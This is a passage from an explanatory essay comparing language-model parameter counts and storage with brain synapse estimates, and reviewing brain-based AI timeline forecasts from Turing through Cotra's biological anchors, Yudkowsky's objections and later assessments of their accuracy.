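| SimpleQA | Isolated facts | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

A model of fixed size gains nearly 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, or about 24 points a year. The factual result rests on only ten models, but the study's own questions about obscure facts produced a similar result across 100 models. Their scores rose by 0.13 points a month at fixed size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If the densing law applied to these facts, the scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* explains the difference by noting that a skill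 can become more compact as methods improve, whereas a model has to store any fact it can't work out, such as the founding year of an obscure university.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size exceed. For 13-billion-parameter models, this score rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard math problems between the earliest and latest models in their data, which run to March 2026. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

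In the same analysis, larger models still had better odds of a correct answer at the end of the period, and size had a stronger effect on mathematics than on MMLU-Pro. But small models already scored 94% on mathematics, so larger models could score only slightly higher. An estimate of how many parameters hard mathematics requires would have been badly wrong if it had been based on the early scores.

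Leaked test questions could explain some of this progress. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage in a different mathematics test, AIME 2025, by checking whether models released after the test scored higher on it than their scores on an older test would predict. They found no clear sign of this in 90 models, but could not rule out a modest effect.

### Capability gained after pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. This further training can leave the number of parameters unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that models straight out of pretraining came close to the best results further training could achieve on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, but fell far short on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

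Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers also helps less with facts than with reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 30 models with and without this option. Scores on factual questions rose for 18 of the models, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points, but there was no benefit for the most obscure facts. Results ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek's V4 Pro to a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, apparently because some models decline to answer more often when they reason first.

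A model often fails to recall facts it has stored, so it can improve on factual questions without storing more. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* separates facts a model never stored from those it stored but can't recall. It attributes many of the errors of leading models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5, to failures of recall. Models therefore show the same gap between stored and retrievable information that complicates storage estimates for brains.

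Later training doesn't erase every effect of the original design. Nakamura and colleagues found that models with too many parameters for their training data were worse at mathematics, and that neither reinforcement learning nor allowing many attempts at each problem removed this disadvantage.

The largest recent gains came on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

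OpenAI does not disclose how many parameters its models have, so outsiders can't tell how much of this rise came from larger models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the difference of almost 30 percentage points came from the software around the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, whose size is also undisclosed, scored 79% with the standard set-up.

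Estimates of these undisclosed sizes are too rough to substitute for disclosed figures. The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* put the earlier GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* criticized. The current version, which corrects the scoring and removes ambiguous questions, gives 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method also counts declining to answer as not knowing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on one set of obscure questions it declined to answer 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the older model.

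### Where storage sets a floor

The number of facts a model must recall sets a minimum for its size. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs at least 5 billion parameters to hold 10 billion bits of facts, and neither better reasoning nor better training methods have noticeably lowered that requirement so far. Size also predicts well how many facts a model knows, but only partly predicts whether it knows a particular fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that models gave the names of prominent places and institutions correctly 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time, probably because texts mention the names far more often. The minimum applies only to facts a model has to recall from its weights, since a model that can search documents needs to store much less.

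People probably have far more storage than this minimum, since even the lowest theoretical capacity for 10¹⁴ synapses far exceeds what memory tests account for. If so, a person with more synapses would not necessarily remember more.

Size partly predicts reasoning ability among models that share a recipe, but predicts it poorly across recipes. Some minimum size must exist, because a model has to hold the procedures it uses and be able to carry them out. But nobody has found a minimum in bits of storage, and Jelassi and colleagues proved that a model can have ample storage and still be too narrow to solve a problem. The number of parameters needed for a given level of mathematics has also fallen so fast that today's smallest successful model gives only an upper limit on the minimum.

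The human brain likewise gives only an upper limit, because its number of synapses is enough for human reasoning but fewer might also be enough. Cross-species comparisons can't supply the lower limit. They suggest that animals with more pallial neurons often have greater ability, but they have not separated the effect of neuron number from those of body size, ancestry and wiring, and none of them measured storage.

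## Forecasts built on brain quantities

Since the 1940s, people have used brain quantities to predict when machines will match humans. Most of these forecasts depend mainly on computing speed, the number of operations a brain performs each second. They use storage or size as a second hardware requirement, or as a step in estimating how much training a model would need.

### Turing's billion bits

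Alan Turing's forecast is unusual because it depends on storage. In a 1947 lecture he put the brain's memory at "about ten thousand million binary digits", or 10¹⁰ bits, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*. The ACE, a computer he had designed, would hold about 200,000 bits. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he mentioned estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits for the brain and preferred the lower ones. He suspected that most of this storage held visual impressions, so he thought about 10⁹ bits should be enough for the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers.

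Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer with 10⁹ bits of storage from a person after five minutes of questioning. He thought such computers probably wouldn't need to be faster than the machines of 1950, and that the main difficulty would be writing the program. At his own rate of about 1,000 digits of program a day, sixty people could write 10⁹ digits in fifty years.

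Computers with 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage were ordinary by 2000, but none played the imitation game as well as Turing had predicted. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that questioners took Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the human in 56% of five-minute games. At 16 bits each, its 405 billion parameters take up 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. Nobody has shown that the game requires that much. But machines had the storage Turing predicted about 25 years before they could play the game that well, so storage did not hold them back.

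### Moravec and Kurzweil on speed and memory

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's processing speed from the retina's. He compared the retina's edge and motion detectors with computer vision programs that do a similar job, and put the retina at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

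Moravec estimated the brain's storage separately from its processing speed. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes. Computers of the time had roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and he was pleased to find the same ratio in the brain.

The match is weak evidence for either number, because he assumed one byte per synapse. Estimates from microscopy range from 10 million to 590 million megabytes. The ratio of memory to speed in computers also reflected how customers chose to spend their money, and it has not lasted. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80,000 megabytes of memory and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each operation counts as an instruction, that is one megabyte per 12,000 MIPS.

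Moravec had made an earlier forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In the book, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and predicted human-level AI for the same date. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level AI did not follow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap hardware to match the brain in the 2020s.

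In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the brain's memory as 10¹⁴ analog values stored at synapses. He expected computers to match it in 2019, after they had matched the brain's speed. At one byte per value, that is 100 terabytes, which in 2019 cost a few thousand dollars on hard disks but hundreds of thousands as fast working memory, so whether the forecast came true depends on the kind of memory. Kurzweil did not think that speed and memory alone would produce intelligence. When he forecast in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match a brain by 2023, he used a speed of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

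### Copying a brain and matching its speed

Storage matters more if the goal is to copy a particular brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, lists the storage needed at different levels of detail. A simulation of spiking neurons and their connections would take roughly 10⁴ terabytes, while one that tracked individual molecules would take more than 10¹⁴. The estimates span a factor of ten billion because it is uncertain how much detail a working copy needs. These figures are not requirements for an AI that isn't a copy.

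Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates speed, but it uses the number of synapses as an input. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, cites Carlsmith's figures of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 signals a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second, and the analyst then has to decide how many operations to count for each signal. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations, such as multiplications) per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities.

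### Cotra's chain from brain to cost

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is the most detailed of these. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which she associates with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central estimate for the brain. She assumed that a model designed by people would be somewhat less efficient and need 10¹⁶.

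Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. To keep up with a person, a model might have to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, a range she based on how often synapses receive signals, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies a model with 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. This is close to the brain's synapse count, but the estimate does not depend on how many bits a synapse stores.

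Larger models need more training data, and she calculated the total computation as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α about 0.8. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience the model needs for each example. It might be short for predicting the next word and very long for learning to run a company. Cotra considered three ranges for H, with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year.

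She combined these with three other anchors. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the 10⁹ seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity, then allows for less efficient learning. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. The genome anchor sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in human DNA.

| Anchor | Parameters | Median training computation | Weight |
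|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Not specified | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Not specified | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The cost of training can be estimated from AlphaStar, a game-playing system that took about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train. At that price per FLOP, even the short-horizon model would cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced in 2020. Cotra therefore projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to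 the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

### What a tenfold change in size does

If the model has to be ten times larger than Cotra assumed, with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much computation per second (F), it needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many training examples. Training then takes 63 times as much computation, which Cotra rounds to a hundredfold, and the medium-horizon median rises from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. If only the number of parameters rises tenfold, training takes 6.3 times as much computation.

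The delay depends on how fast effective computation (available computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) puts the gap in Cotra's forecast at twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it between 2020 and 2052 requires average growth of 2.4-fold a year. Alexander reports that Cotra expected 3.6-fold annual growth and that later data showed 10.7-fold growth.

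| Growth per year | Delay if the whole model is ten times larger | Delay if only the parameters increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 3.6-fold | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

Estimates of the brain's synapse count differ tenfold, which therefore moves the forecast date by five years at most. A millionfold error, like the gap between estimates from microscopy and from memory tests, would move it by 29 years at the slowest rate if it affected both parameters and computation.

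### A small genome and a large brain

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that a brain's initial design must be compact. Naming one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list for 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity, so the genome must contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections.

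The genome's size limits how much of the brain's design can come from DNA, but not how much an adult brain stores, because experience can add far more. It also doesn't limit the computation needed to discover the rules encoded in DNA, because even a short set of rules can be very hard to find.

Cotra used the genome as an anchor in case researchers could search for a compact recipe as evolution did. A model with one parameter per byte of the genome would perform about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second, instead of about 30. She doubted that anyone could design one soon. The ratio of one parameter per byte is also arbitrary. If each parameter holds 2 bits, as in the biography experiments, storing the genome's information would take four times as many parameters and about three times as much training computation.

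Mice gave Cotra another reason for doubt, because their genome is about the same size as ours. If genome size determined the cost, training a model that could pick up new video games quickly would have cost only about $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed. She gave more weight to the idea that the genome indicates how much long-horizon training an ordinary network needs.

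### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks none of these calculations helps predict when AI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and chips obviously use energy differently, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. In his view, comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it. The objection applies equally to size, since an engineer can't infer from the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses how many parameters another design would need.

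In his account, the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI requires at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The brain shows how much computing power evolution needed with methods unlike ours. As researchers learn more, the requirement falls until it meets the rising supply, and nobody can say in advance where the two will cross.

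Yudkowsky is confident that AI could eventually need less computation than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence with less computation. He also says the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, but that is weak evidence that the brain wastes operations, because the figure measures energy use.

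Cotra's forecast allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this rate against the past and found it implies that researchers could have matched the AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much computation as the 2021 systems used. But in 2006 researchers had barely begun to train deep networks and had no good way to use the extra computation. A steady rate may therefore fail to account for new methods, though it can describe improvements to a known one.

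He also doesn't think wide error bars help, because averaging several irrelevant estimates produces another irrelevant estimate. He cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always place human-level AI thirty years away. A 2020 forecast centred on about 2050 fits this rule.

### Loose bounds and better guesses

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the critique misread the report's purpose. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he points out that Cotra does not assume AI will arrive by the route whose cost she estimated. Someone may find a cheaper route before anyone can afford that one. He therefore treats her estimate as a soft upper bound on when AI will arrive, an idea he also defends in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

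Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. Estimating what a method requires gives an upper bound only if the method works. He expected a scaled-up GPT model to level off at about the ability he imagined for GPT-4. The brain's example does not show that the method would work either, because it does not show how to arrange 10¹⁴ parameters.

Evolution is a better existence proof because it produced a working arrangement without any understanding. Cotra estimated that about 10²¹ worm-sized animals, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough with 2020 methods. Engineers could use smaller populations than nature did and clearer tests of success, but they would also need suitable environments for the animals to learn in, which she assumed they would have. At AlphaStar's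 price per FLOP, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost $10²⁴, so this bound is far too loose to give a useful date.

Karnofsky also argues that a wide probability distribution improves on the feeling many people start from, that human-level AI is nowhere close, because the distribution's assumptions can be checked and corrected. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, he writes that a version of the model with more conservative assumptions, including slower hardware progress, still gave a 50% chance by 2100. He does not claim that the model should persuade someone who expects AI sooner for other reasons. He also denies that Platt's law describes the report's results, since his own median was 40 years away and others who used the same report expected AI within 15 years.

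A comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives as a further reason to model computation that the computation used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour has grown by only a few. This is a good reason to track computing power, but it doesn't show that we can use the brain to estimate how much is enough.

### How the forecasts have fared

Alexander judges that Cotra correctly identified the main cause of progress but that her forecast date was about twenty years too late. AI did improve mainly because companies trained it with more computation, and she roughly anticipated how much they would spend. Her largest error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. According to later data, the gain was 200% a year.

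Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

John Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 revision of the model by Tom Davidson, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030. If human-level AI arrives around then, that will be weak evidence about whether the brain figures were right, because at 10.7-fold growth, making the required model a thousand times larger, in both parameters and computation, delays the arrival by only about five years.

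The estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters has not yet been clearly tested. Kimi K3 has about 1% as many, and even the top of the range that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives for GPT-5.5 is only 5% of the estimate. Much smaller models evidently do a great deal of valuable work. But the tenfold acceleration in economic growth that Cotra had in mind has not happened, so transformative AI may still need larger models.

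The evaluation group METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the limit was about an hour. Alexander used earlier METR results to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, arguing that models could already do tasks lasting seconds without being human-level. But METR measures the length of the tasks models complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each training example. A model trained mostly on short examples might still learn to complete long tasks, as Cotra suggested.

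By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. She explained in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she was now using a lower bar for transformative AI and found short-horizon training more plausible, neither of which involves a new measurement of the brain.

Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He expected AI well before 2050, which looks right, but no new paradigm had replaced deep learning when Alexander reviewed the forecasts in February 2026. Models have advanced far beyond GPT-4, but developers have added reinforcement learning and other methods, so this progress did not test scaling alone. Yudkowsky gave the mixture of experts as an example of an advance that could undermine Cotra's calculations. He doubted that the design would succeed, but it is now common.

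Moravec's 1998 forecast was close on the date, since very capable AI arrived in the 2020s. But he estimated only the computation needed to run a mind and left out the far greater amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky points out that nobody in 1988 could have known that AI would depend on huge separate training runs. The nearly correct date therefore doesn't confirm Moravec's estimate for the brain.

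Forecasters who did not start from brains also underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and the public made the largest errors. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters disagreed substantially with Cotra about hardware costs, spending and algorithms, according to FRI's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The tournament had no question on how much computation transformative AI would take to train, the one part of her model that rests on the brain.
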